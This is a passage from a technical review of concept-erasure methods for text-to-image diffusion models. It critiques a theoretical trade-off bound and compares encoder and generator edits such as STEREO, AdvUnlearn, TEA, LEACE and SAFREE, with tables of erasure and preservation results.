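The theorem doesn't depend on which part of the model an edit changes, so editing the text encoder would not by itself avoid the bound. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the generator's limited capacity, arguing that removing every trace of a concept requires changing weights that other prompts also use.

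### Gaps in the proof

The coefficient $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, but $\gamma$ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. The last step of the proof works only if at least a fraction $\kappa$ of those prompts fall in the overlap, which Wang and colleagues add as a third assumption in an appendix. If there are 1,000 other concepts and only seven overlap with "horse", at most 0.7% of the prompts can fall in the overlap, and the minimum for $\gamma$ shrinks from 4.4 to 0.04. The assumption is more plausible if the average covers only concepts close to the target, as it does in the experiments.

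A more serious gap concerns prompts such as "a donkey in a field". Horse vectors have to move because the probability of a horse has to fall. The proof applies the same minimum movement to the donkey prompt because its vector may lie within $\rho$ of a horse vector. But smoothness then implies that the prompt already produces a horse with a probability of at least $1-L\rho$, and the minimum movement shrinks to $(1-\varepsilon)/L-\rho$. If the original model never draws a horse from the donkey prompt, the probability doesn't have to fall, so smoothness forces no movement. The forced movement is greatest for prompts that already gave horses, such as "a mare in a field", which the erasure is meant to change.

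The theorem therefore makes damage to donkeys plausible without establishing it, and the case depends mainly on the experiments.

### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues erased dog, bear, horse, cat and castle from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They tested each edited model with the target's name, with indirect prompts, with the names of close concepts, and with unrelated concepts such as "cactus". The indirect prompts use words that often accompany the target in captions, such as "jockey" and "saddle" for a horse. They used CLIP to assign each picture one of 65 labels.

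Of the methods not yet described, EDiff, SalUn, CPE, TRUST and STEREO train the generator. SEOT, SAFREE, SLD and SAeUron leave its weights unchanged and intervene while it runs. The table gives averages over the five targets (four for SAeUron). The last two columns are relative to the unedited model.

| Edit | Target absent, by name | Target drawn from indirect prompts | Listed neighbors kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
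|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 58.7% | 100% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% | 98.7% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 20.9% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| EDiff | 79.4% | 17.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 12.8% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
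| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

TRUST and CPE are designed to spare other concepts. TRUST removed the named target in 94.2% of pictures and kept 76.4% of the neighbors, while CPE removed the target in 99.6% and kept 71.9%. No method averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbors, though these cutoffs are arbitrary and TRUST missed the second by less than four points.

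SEOT and STEREO are near opposite ends of the range. SEOT adjusts the prompt's embedding for each picture to suppress the target. This spares most neighbors, but indirect prompts still produce the target in 24.5% of pictures. STEREO first searches for embeddings that still lead to the target, then trains the generator to suppress the whole set of directions they span. (The 99.8% for STEREO is from the summary of results. The figures for the separate targets average 98.5%.)

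SLD and RECE leaked slightly less than STEREO on indirect prompts and kept about three times as many neighboring concepts, so thorough erasure alone doesn't explain STEREO's damage. When the target was "horse", STEREO also kept only 27% of unrelated concepts, a loss that can't be explained by overlap with horses.

### Overlap and damage

Wang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ inside the generator with the procedure they used for text embeddings, starting from ten candidate neighbors per target. For STEREO, the share of neighbors that survived fell steadily as $\kappa$ rose:

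| Target | Estimated $\kappa$ | Listed neighbors | Kept after STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 32.0% |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.6% |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 14.7% |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 13.8% |
| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 1.8% |

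Four of these targets have nearly the same $\kappa$, so the trend could reflect a difference between animals and buildings. To fill the gap in $\kappa$, Wang and colleagues tested four methods on snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, whose values range from 0.37 to 0.83. The average share of neighbors that were kept fell at every step, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

Combining the published figures for all ten targets gives a rank correlation of −0.81 between $\kappa$ and neighbors kept for STEREO, the most destructive method (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). This relationship is fairly clear, but it is almost absent for ESD, a milder method, where the correlation is only −0.15.

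On SDXL, Wang and colleagues tested only ESD. It kept 90.9% of neighbors for cat (overlap estimate $\kappa=0.65$), 85.0% for castle (0.72) and 77.1% for dog (0.92). Retention fell as $\kappa$ rose, which fits the theorem, although three targets are very few. When the prompt named the target, ESD removed it in 99% of pictures for cat and 91% for castle. It therefore passed both cutoffs on two of the three targets, with $\kappa$ well above the 0.27 estimated for castle in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

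Results were much worse on FLUX.1. ESD removed the named target in 78% to 85% of pictures, but kept only 36% to 41% of the neighbors and at least 95% of unrelated concepts. By the same estimate, FLUX.1's T5 embeddings had no overlap for these targets, so editing the generator can damage neighbors even when the text encoder separates concepts well. Part of the difference may come from training, which lasted 500 steps on FLUX.1 and 200 on the other models. Wang and colleagues couldn't test the role of $\kappa$ on FLUX.1 because their estimate inside the generator was close to 1 even for airplanes and teapots.

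### Labradors as collateral damage

All five listed neighbors of "dog" are dogs. A complete erasure should remove puppies and labradors too, so STEREO's 1.8% mostly reflects success. ESD kept 93.5% of the same list, so the supposedly erased concept leaked through its subtypes, and the model still drew labradors and beagles almost as often as before.

The same problem affects most of the other lists. Ponies, mares, stallions and foals are horses, and a kitten is a cat. All the listed neighbors of "snake", "fish" and "tree" are kinds of snake, fish and tree. Wang and colleagues even treat "stallion" as a synonym for "horse" when they estimate $L$ and as a neighbor to preserve when they measure damage.

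If the related concepts include subtypes, the trade-off is partly a matter of definition. The error $\varepsilon$ covers every prompt, including "a mare in a field", and a model cannot draw a mare without drawing a horse.

An appendix shows how much of the overlap for "horse" comes from each listed neighbor:

| Listed neighbor | A kind of horse? | Share of horse vectors it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mare | Yes | 0.78 |
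| Pony | Yes | 0.72 |
| Stallion | Yes | 0.66 |
| Foal | Yes | 0.38 |
| Donkey | No | 0.41 |
| Zebra | No | 0.30 |
| Mule | No | 0.22 |

Mares alone account for 0.78 of the total of 0.81. Donkeys alone cover 0.41, so donkeys, zebras and mules together cover between 0.41 and 0.81. "Horse" therefore still has a substantial overlap without its subtypes. "Dog", which has the highest $\kappa$ of the original five targets, has no measured overlap with any other kind of animal. Foxes, coyotes and jackals were among the candidates, but none was close enough to count.

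The test can also wrongly count a concept as erased because "labrador" is one of the classifier's 65 labels. If an edited model generates a labrador for the prompt "dog" and CLIP labels it correctly, the test counts "dog" as erased.

Some of the damage is real. STEREO kept an average of 14.7% across the seven neighbors of "horse". Even if it removed every pony, mare, stallion and foal, the average for donkeys, zebras and mules would be at most 34%. But other methods may do better than the published scores suggest. After AdvUnlearn erased "cat", neither the name nor the indirect prompts produced a cat, and 72.4% of neighbors survived. If kittens had disappeared completely, as they should, the lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs would average 90.5%. If all the kittens had survived, the figure would be 65.5%. A fairer list of neighbors could therefore put AdvUnlearn above both cutoffs for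 this target.

The three combinations that Wang and colleagues present as clean erasures also look different on closer inspection:

| Target and edit | Target absent, by name | Neighbors kept | Indirect prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle, SEOT | 98.0% | 98.2% | 9.5% → 6.5% |
| Castle, AdvUnlearn | 100% | 83.1% | 9.5% → 1.0% |
| Snake, ESD | 97.9% | 81.3% | 6.0% → 6.8% |

Only AdvUnlearn removed most of the leakage through indirect prompts. ESD did not reduce this leakage at all for "snake", and the neighbors ESD kept are cobras, pythons and other snakes.

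Other recent papers differ on how hard it is to preserve neighbors that really are distinct. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes preserving close peers as an unsolved problem, such as keeping Will Smith when erasing Barack Obama. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) reports robust erasure without loss of other abilities. Its method, PARSE, uses the generator's predictions to choose which nearby concepts to erase and which to keep. PARSE was not among the thirteen methods, so it has yet to be compared directly with them on the same neighbors.

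### A constant fitted to the result

Wang and colleagues also tested the bound in its own units by measuring how far each edit moved the vectors of neighbor prompts. For STEREO, the average distance was 75.9 for castle and between 233 and 257 for the four animals. They then asked which value of $L$ would make the bound exactly equal to each measured distance:

$$L=\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{\text{measured distance}}$$

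They also add 0.05 to the distance, which makes almost no difference. The answer was between 0.0032 and 0.0035 for all five targets. They take this as a sign that STEREO operates close to the minimum.

This calculation estimates $L$ from the same distances that $L$ is supposed to explain. A constant result shows that distance rises in proportion to $\kappa$, but not that STEREO is near the minimum. If the true $L$ were ten times larger, the minimum would be ten times lower and the same pattern would appear. The separate estimate of 0.174 can't be used to check this, because Wang and colleagues measured it at a different layer and averaged the vectors differently.

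AdvUnlearn's results for "cat" count against their reading. It erased cats more completely than STEREO but moved the neighbors less than half as far (110.5 compared with 234.2). If the same constant applied to both methods, STEREO would have to have moved the neighbors well beyond the minimum the theorem requires. The theorem allows a different constant for each edited model, but then the thirteen methods don't share one trade-off curve.

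The proportional pattern also depends on the choice of layer. Wang and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ in the middle of the generator but measured the distances at a later layer. They also report $\kappa$ at the later layer, where it is 0.39 for castle and only 0.36 for cat. With those values, the inferred $L$ varies more than threefold, from 0.0015 to 0.0050. The pattern also depends on the denoising step, since castle's $\kappa$ is 0.77 at step 10 of 50, close to the value for most of the animals, and 0.27 at step 25.

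Finally, distance is a poor measure of damage. When the target was "dog", ESD and STEREO moved the listed neighbors by similar distances (235.4 and 257.0), but ESD kept 93.5% of them and STEREO kept 1.8%. Smoothness limits how much a picture can change when its vector moves a given distance, but it doesn't require the picture to change. A minimum for $\gamma$ therefore doesn't set a minimum for the number of neighbors lost.

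### A guarantee against linear readers

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a narrower but exact guarantee. It shows how to change a set of embeddings so that no linear reader can detect a chosen concept. A linear reader bases its prediction on a weighted sum of an embedding's entries plus a constant.

Let $X$ be a prompt's embedding, and let $Z$ be 1 if the prompt is about a horse and 0 otherwise. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear reader can do better than a constant guess exactly when the two groups have the same mean:

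$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=1]=\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=0]$$

Equal means are enough because a linear reader's average output for a group is its output for the group's mean, so the average output is the same for every group. For any convex measure of error, a reader that always gave this average would do at least as well as the original.

Their eraser changes each embedding $x$ to

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

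The matrix $W$ rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ picks out the direction in which the two means differ, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. Of all edits of the form $Ax+b$ that make the means equal, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change. In a test on short biographies, LEACE reduced linear detection of gender to chance, while accuracy in predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

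A generator processes embeddings nonlinearly, through the softmax and many later operations. Suppose that an embedding is a single number, that horse prompts have the values −1 and 1 equally often, and that all other prompts have the value 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but squaring the number would identify every horse prompt.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured this gap on photographs of faces, using four image encoders that included CLIP's. They applied LEACE to 85 combinations of attributes and trained new classifiers to detect the erased attribute. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a picture with the attribute above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On new pictures, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. The linear classifiers slightly exceeded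 0.5 because LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser.

He and colleagues also proved that linear erasure damages concepts correlated with the erased one. Suppose that 80% of horse prompts and 30% of other prompts describe outdoor scenes. A linear score that is one point higher for outdoor scenes, whether or not they include horses, will average half a point higher for horse prompts. LEACE has to remove that difference, so any linear score for "outdoors" that survives must rate horse prompts differently from other prompts with the same setting.

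Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the two are correlated in chest X-rays. When the presence of a chest tube was erased, a linear reader's score for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. This trade-off follows from correlation alone, without a smoothness assumption or a fitted constant. Both the trade-off and the protection apply only to linear readers.

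A concept erased so that no single linear classifier can recover it can still be recovered with a slightly more complex setup. According to *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), a classifier with two possible answers can't leak the erased concept under certain assumptions, but the predictions of a similar classifier with three or more can reveal it completely.

Linear edits can still work well in generators, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that subtracting a concept's direction from the model's internal vectors, a common way of removing the concept, is a special case of LEACE. They also adapted LEACE to swap concepts in SDXL's cross-attention layers. When they swapped "horse" for "motorcycle", the match between pictures from horse prompts and the word "horse" fell from 71.0 to 51.2, about the same as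 for ordinary pictures of motorcycles. Pictures of cows barely changed. The swap also turned requested motorcycles into horses, which their own method, MidSteer, avoided. *CGCE* (2025) found that in FLUX, with T5 as the text encoder, projecting the prompt's embedding away from a concept only partly removed it from the pictures.

A guarantee for image generators would have to hold against nonlinear readers too. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking them is intractable without damaging other information, unless the process that produced the data is known in detail. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports an eraser that reduced nonlinear readers to near chance in some settings, but a better reader than those tested might still succeed. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an eraser that blocks every reader, but the embeddings must have finitely many possible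 values and their distribution must be known. For an image generator, that distribution would have to include every way people might ask for a horse.

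## Experiments that change the text encoder

An edit to the text encoder can move the embedding of "steed" away from that of "donkey" if the two are nearly the same, which an edit to the generator cannot do. It replaces the encoder $\tau$ with a new one, $\tau'$, but doesn't change $h(z)$, the probability that embedding $z$ produces a horse. The edit succeeds if $h(\tau'(p))$ is close to zero for every prompt $p$ that used to produce a horse.

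Most tests of this approach tried to erase explicit content, painters' styles or celebrities. The evidence on ordinary objects is thinner.

### How TEA trains an encoder

TEA, the method of Farashah and colleagues, changes only the text encoder. For a horse, it would work like this:

1. A language model writes 50 prompts that contain the target. For each one it also writes five anchor prompts, which keep the scene but leave out the target. For "a horse in a field", an anchor might be "a cow in a field".
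2. The encoder turns all these prompts into token vectors. A small second network, the discriminator, takes one token vector $v$ at a time and estimates the probability $D(v)$ that it came from a prompt with the target.
3. A training step improves the discriminator. The next step changes the encoder so that the discriminator mistakes target prompts for anchors.
4. The two steps alternate for two passes through the 250 pairs.

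With $v^c_t$ for the token vectors of a target prompt and $v^a_t$ for those of an anchor, the discriminator minimizes

$$L_D=-\operatorname*{avg}_t\log D(v^c_t)-\operatorname*{avg}_t\log\big(1-D(v^a_t)\big)$$

and the encoder minimizes

$$L_{\text{enc}}=-\lambda_1\operatorname*{avg}_t\log\big(1-D(v^c_t)\big)+\lambda_2\operatorname*{avg}_t\big(1-\cos(v^a_t,\;v^{a,\text{old}}_t)\big)$$

The second term of $L_{\text{enc}}$, the preservation loss, keeps each anchor vector close to $v^{a,\text{old}}_t$, the vector from the original encoder. The training does not use the generator and takes about five seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

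Farashah and colleagues tested whether the discriminator needs to cover every word. When they aligned only the words that name the target, 11.8% of test prompts still produced it, compared with 1.1% when they aligned all positions except padding. This fits the earlier finding that later positions in the embedding also carry the concept.

The anchors don't have to name a substitute. Farashah and colleagues made a second set by deleting the target from each prompt without replacing it, and the average rate rose only to 2.5%. But the preservation loss covers only the anchors, so a TEA edit for "horse" would directly protect "donkey" only if some anchor mentioned a donkey.

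### What the bound covers

Proposition 1 in the TEA paper explains why alignment should work. Let $R_c$ be the average probability of a horse over prompts that used to give one, and $R_{\neg c}$ the average over prompts that did not. Both averages are for the edited model. Then

$$R_c\le R_{\neg c}+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H},\qquad \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}=\max_{\eta}\big|P_c(\eta=1)-P_{\neg c}(\eta=1)\big|$$

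where $\eta$ runs over a class of classifiers that label an embedding 1 or 0, and $P_c$ and $P_{\neg c}$ are the shares of the two groups that get the label 1.

For any threshold $t$, testing whether $h(z)$ is above $t$ is a classifier, so the shares of the two groups above $t$ differ by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$. The average of $h$ over a group is the integral of that share from $t=0$ to $t=1$, so the two averages also differ by at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$.

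Suppose the best classifier labels 55% of horse prompts and 45% of the others as 1, and the others give a horse 1% of the time. The edited model then draws a horse from at most 11% of horse prompts. (These numbers are invented.)

That 11% is an average over one distribution of prompts. If "steed" appears in 5% of them, every "steed" prompt could still produce a horse without exceeding the bound. The bound doesn't limit how often a phrase that never occurs in the distribution produces a horse. Wang and colleagues' erasure error, by contrast, was the worst case over all prompts.

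Training also doesn't establish that $d_{\mathcal H}$ is small. The bound needs a class of classifiers that includes the thresholds on $h$, and $h$ depends on everything the generator does with the whole embedding. TEA's discriminator has two layers and takes one token vector at a time, so it can fail to separate embeddings that the generator still responds to differently. Farashah and colleagues checked the result with linear classifiers on averaged token vectors. Target prompts and anchors became harder to separate in every transformer layer, especially the last ones, while target prompts and unrelated captions stayed easy to separate, so the training did not simply merge all embeddings. But nonlinear classifiers can recover much that linear ones miss, as the tests of LEACE showed.

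### TEA's results

Farashah and colleagues measured how often models still produced explicit images on three public sets of test prompts. The prompts come from research on getting around safeguards, so the rates describe hard cases, not ordinary use. The average rate fell from 92.6% to 1.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 42.8% to 7.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. About 1% of the original rate remained in the older model and about 18% in the newer one, which has three encoders, including T5.

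The language model that wrote the training prompts did not write the test prompts, so TEA did better than its bound guarantees. It also removed more than 99% of detections on 4,703 prompts from users of image generators.

When Farashah and colleagues erased celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier recognized the erased people in less than 1% of the pictures meant to show them. At least 96.8% of those pictures still contained a face, so missing faces seldom explain the low recognition rate. Erasure had a moderate effect on pictures of 100 other celebrities, whom the classifier recognized in 89.8% of pictures before any erasure, 89.7% after one and 82.6% after ten.

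TEA did worse on painters' styles. Farashah and colleagues compared images before and after the edit using LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look. After TEA erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score was 0.40 for pictures in his style and 0.18 for pictures in other artists' styles. With UCE, the scores were 0.25 and 0.05. TEA changed pictures in other artists' styles almost half as much as those in Van Gogh's, while UCE changed them a fifth as much. LPIPS doesn't measure whether a style is still recognizable, so part of the change to other artists' styles may be harmless.

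### The same loss in two places

TEA differs from generator edits in its loss and training data as well as the part of the model it changes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They used the same losses on either the text encoder or the generator of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

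One loss was ESD's. The other belongs to their own method, AdvUnlearn, whose training repeatedly looks for inputs that bring the target back and then applies ESD's loss to them. AdvUnlearn also has a preservation term:

$$L=L_{\text{ESD}}(c')+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\tilde c)\rVert^2$$

Here $c'$ is the input that the search found, and $\tilde c$ comes from a list of 243 plain prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by an object, from which a language model had removed prompts related to the target. The next table shows how often test prompts still produced explicit content, and the FID for ordinary pictures (lower is better).

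| Loss | Part trained | Content still produced | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | Generator | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Generator | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

Moving ESD's loss to the encoder almost eliminated the content but ruined ordinary pictures, because every prompt passes through the encoder and ESD's loss has no term that protects any of them. AdvUnlearn's preservation term restored the quality but also let some of the erased content return. At about the same picture quality, training the encoder still erased more than training the generator did. This is the strongest direct evidence that it matters which component is trained.

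AdvUnlearn also suppressed objects. With 50 test prompts per object, the edited model drew a church in 6% of cases, a parachute in 14%, a tench (a freshwater fish) in 4% and a garbage truck in 8%. After ESD, the model drew a church in 60% of cases. Training only the encoder's first layer was enough for objects and styles, which matches the location that causal tracing found in CLIP. Suppressing explicit content required training more layers.

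AdvUnlearn is the only one of these encoder edits with results on close neighbors of an object, and it still showed the trade-off in the comparison of thirteen methods.

### Where the target's embedding should go

An encoder edit needs a new place for the target's embedding, and the published methods choose very different ones.

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) trains CLIP's text and image encoders to move each unsafe caption's embedding toward the original embedding of a matching safe caption. The training data consists of 165,000 sets, each with a safe caption, its picture and an unsafe version of both. Two losses pull the unsafe captions and pictures toward their safe partners, and two keep the safe ones where they were.

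They then put the new text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on two sets of unsafe prompts. On prompts written by the language model that also wrote the training captions, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 26.2% to 3.6%, a relative reduction of 86%. On prompts from real users, it fell from 35.7% to 22.2%, a relative reduction of 38%. An average over familiar wording can therefore be a poor predictor of results on other wording, and TEA's bound has the same weakness.

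The test of preservation has the same limit. Safe-CLIP's first choice of caption for a safe picture was correct 45.3% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the original CLIP, but the test captions came from the same collection as the training captions. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, found that such training often causes large drops in CLIP's performance on other tasks. They attribute the drops to loss functions that force each unsafe concept toward one fixed target. Redirecting each concept to its closest safe alternative recovered up to 8 percentage points of accuracy in recognizing images without task-specific training. This agrees with Bui and colleagues' finding that, when editing generators, the best replacement for a concept is a closely related one.

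Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (2025), do the opposite. Their method, Distorting Embedding Space or DES, picks the safe caption that is least similar to the unsafe one. It then subtracts the direction of the target's name:

$$t=s^*-\beta\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

where $s^*$ is the embedding of the chosen caption and $n$ that of the name. One loss moves the unsafe prompt to $t$, another holds safe prompts in place, and a third gives the name itself the embedding of an empty prompt.

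Ahn and Jung assume that a larger move makes the erasure more robust, but a larger move also discards the rest of the request. If DES erased "horse", "a horse in a field" might end up near "a bowl of soup" and lose the field as well. In one of their examples, an unsafe prompt produces a painting of a fox. That may be fine for explicit content, but after "horse" is erased, someone who asks for a jockey at a racetrack should still get one.

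Farashah and colleagues tested all four encoder edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same prompts. They also included GLoCE, which gives the generator small modules that switch on only for the target. The CLIP score and FID were measured on ordinary pictures.

| Edit | Part changed | Explicit content still produced | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.6% | 31.45 | – |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 56.0% | 31.10 | 10.3 |
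| UCE | Generator | 43.4% | 31.28 | 11.8 |
| ESD | Generator | 32.6% | 30.55 | 12.0 |
| GLoCE | Generator | 3.1% | 30.16 | 14.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 1.4% | 29.17 | 14.4 |
| DES | Text encoder | 1.2% | 30.48 | 14.1 |
| TEA | Text encoder | 1.1% | 30.72 | 14.0 |

The last three rates are the lowest in the table and too close to rank. Changing the encoder does not guarantee a low rate, since Safe-CLIP changes it and still leaves more than half of the content. Nor is the change necessary, since GLoCE comes within two points of TEA without changing the encoder. In these figures, the edits that erase the most content also change ordinary pictures the most.

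### One edited encoder in several generators

Kim and Qi see an advantage in editing the text encoder because other generators with the same encoder can use the edits. They also note that such edits need a large, carefully built dataset, but TEA used only 250 pairs, which weakens this objection.

FLUX.1-dev uses CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XXL, two of the three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Farashah and colleagues took the two encoders that TEA had edited for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and loaded them into FLUX.1-dev without further training. The average rate of explicit content fell from 66.2% to 24.5%.

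In a similar test, Zhang and colleagues took the encoder trained with AdvUnlearn in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and put it into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two customized models, DreamShaper and Protogen.

| Edit | Moved to | Before | After | Share of the original rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.7% | 16.2% | 17% |
| TEA | FLUX.1-dev | 66.2% | 24.5% | 37% |
| AdvUnlearn | Protogen | 83.1% | 43.0% | 52% |
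| AdvUnlearn | DreamShaper | 90.1% | 61.3% | 68% |

The two groups used different prompts, so we can't tell from the table which edit transfers better. The results do show that a compatible encoder isn't enough for full transfer. For AdvUnlearn, the reason is clear, because its loss is computed through the generator of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training moves embeddings to places where that generator stops drawing the target, and another generator may respond differently to the same embeddings.

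TEA's training doesn't involve a generator. If its edited encoders gave target prompts and anchors the same distribution of embeddings, any generator would produce the same distribution of images for both, and the erasure would carry over completely. The remaining 24.5% suggests that the embedding distributions still differ, at least for the wording in the test prompts, and that the difference affects what FLUX.1 generates.

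On two of the three prompt sets, the rate of flagged images from FLUX.1-dev fell to 12.2% and 13.2%, but on the third it fell only from 72.2% to 48.1%. Farashah and colleagues examined images that were still flagged and found that some were false positives, showing clothed people whose bare shoulders, midriffs or upper chests had triggered the detector.

They then had LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether images are safe, rate the same pictures. On the third set, it flagged 46.8% of the unedited model's pictures and 16.5% of the edited model's. These percentages match a set of 79 pictures, so LlavaGuard flagged 13 of the edited model's pictures, while the first judge had flagged 38. On the other two sets, LlavaGuard flagged less than 1%.

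LlavaGuard also flags far fewer pictures overall. On one set it flagged 11.5% of the unedited model's pictures, where the first detector had flagged 67.9%. A fair comparison therefore uses the same detector before and after the edit. Averaged over the three sets, LlavaGuard's rate fell from 26.3% to 5.9%, which leaves 22% of the original rate instead of 37%. The transfer worked better than the first figures suggest but was still incomplete. Farashah and colleagues used LlavaGuard only after seeing a surprising result, and they did not apply it to the other methods or to Stable Diffusion 3.5.

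Results for DES show how much such rates depend on the set-up. Ahn and Jung trained FLUX.1's encoders one by one and report that the average rate fell from 56.4% to 8.9% (their abstract gives 9.5%). Farashah and colleagues measured 31.8% for DES in FLUX.1-dev. The two groups used some of the same prompt collections, but on one of them the unedited model scored 36% in one paper and 68% in the other. Comparing methods within one paper is therefore more reliable than comparing them across papers.

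### Removing a direction from the embedding

A developer can also leave the encoder's weights alone and correct the embedding on its way to the generator. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, do this with a projection. They collect the embeddings of several phrases for the target as the columns of a matrix $C$. The matrix

$$P_C=C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

keeps the part of a vector that is a combination of those columns, and $I-P_C$ keeps the rest.

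SAFREE first decides which words to correct. It averages the prompt's token vectors with one word left out and measures how much of the average lies outside the target's subspace. If leaving out "horse" makes that part more than 1% longer than the mean for the other words, "horse" must have been pulling the prompt toward the target. SAFREE replaces the vector $p$ of each such word with

$$p'=P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p$$

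where $P_I$ projects onto the space spanned by the prompt's own averages, so that the result still resembles the prompt. The correction applies only during some of the denoising steps, normally five to seven. A further step adjusts features inside the generator, so SAFREE's results don't come from the projection alone.

The projection has trouble with overlapping concepts. For one target vector $c$ and another vector $s$, both of length one, it leaves

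$$s-\cos(c,s)\,c,\qquad\text{with length}\quad\sqrt{1-\cos(c,s)^2}$$

Given *CRCE*'s distances around "dog", removing the "dog" direction leaves "cat" with 41% of its length and "guide dog" with 52%. The projection therefore removes more of "cat", which should be kept, than of "guide dog", which should be erased. As with UCE, what remains of "guide dog" may be enough to draw a dog. Adding "guide dog" to $C$ would remove it entirely, but each new column can only shrink what is left of "cat". These distances are between summary vectors, whereas SAFREE corrects single tokens.

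In tests on painters' styles, SAFREE removed the targeted style more effectively than UCE but also disturbed other styles more. Yoon and colleagues used each method to erase Van Gogh's style, then asked GPT-4o to name the artist of each picture. GPT-4o still named Van Gogh in 35% of the pictures meant to be in his style with SAFREE and 95% with UCE. For other artists, it named the right one in 85% of pictures with SAFREE and 98% with UCE, compared with 95% for the unedited model. SAFREE also worked without changes on the newer models SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, where it reduced unsafe pictures by 48% and 47%. Generating each picture was about 45% slower with SAFREE than with UCE.

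*InGuard* (2026) refines the idea in a component called SAGE. A classifier first selects which concept's subspace to remove, and SAGE then blends each word's original and projected vectors instead of using one or the other. Smaller corrections for weakly related words should reduce damage to neighbors, but blending doesn't change which words overlap with the target.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, use a projection for protection instead. HOSE leaves the embedding unchanged and edits the key and value matrices in the generator's cross-attention. It takes the vectors of many concepts to keep, $C_P$, and finds the directions in which they have almost no content:

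$$C_PC_P^{\top}=U\Lambda U^{\top},\qquad P=U_{\le\varepsilon}U_{\le\varepsilon}^{\top}$$

The columns of $U_{\le\varepsilon}$ are the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most $\varepsilon$. The new matrix is $W+\Delta W P$, so the edit barely affects anything that lies in the main directions of the kept concepts. Like the exact protection of a neighbor in double projections, this method can do little if the target differs from its replacement mainly in protected directions.

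The threshold $\varepsilon$ controls the trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving image quality. When Wei and colleagues erased explicit content with the strict threshold in every layer, 178 of the original 560 detections remained and ordinary pictures were as good as before. With the loose threshold, 54 remained, but FID rose from 32.6 to 40.3. HOSE uses stricter thresholds in shallow layers and looser ones in deep layers, which left 116 detections and an FID of 34.9.

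Its results on objects depended on which object was erased. Erasing parachutes lowered their detection by 97 percentage points, but erasing cassette players lowered theirs by only 56. Wei and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to how much meaning "cassette player" shares with other electronic devices. Erasing the tench lowered its own detection by 64 points, and detection of churches and cassette players by 11 points each. Most of these figures match counts out of 36 pictures, so 11 points is probably four pictures.

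### Several encoders and the way back

When a model has several text encoders and only one is edited, the others can still transmit the target concept. This probably explains HiRM's modest effect in FLUX. TEA therefore trains a separate discriminator for each of Stable Diffusion 3.5's three encoders.

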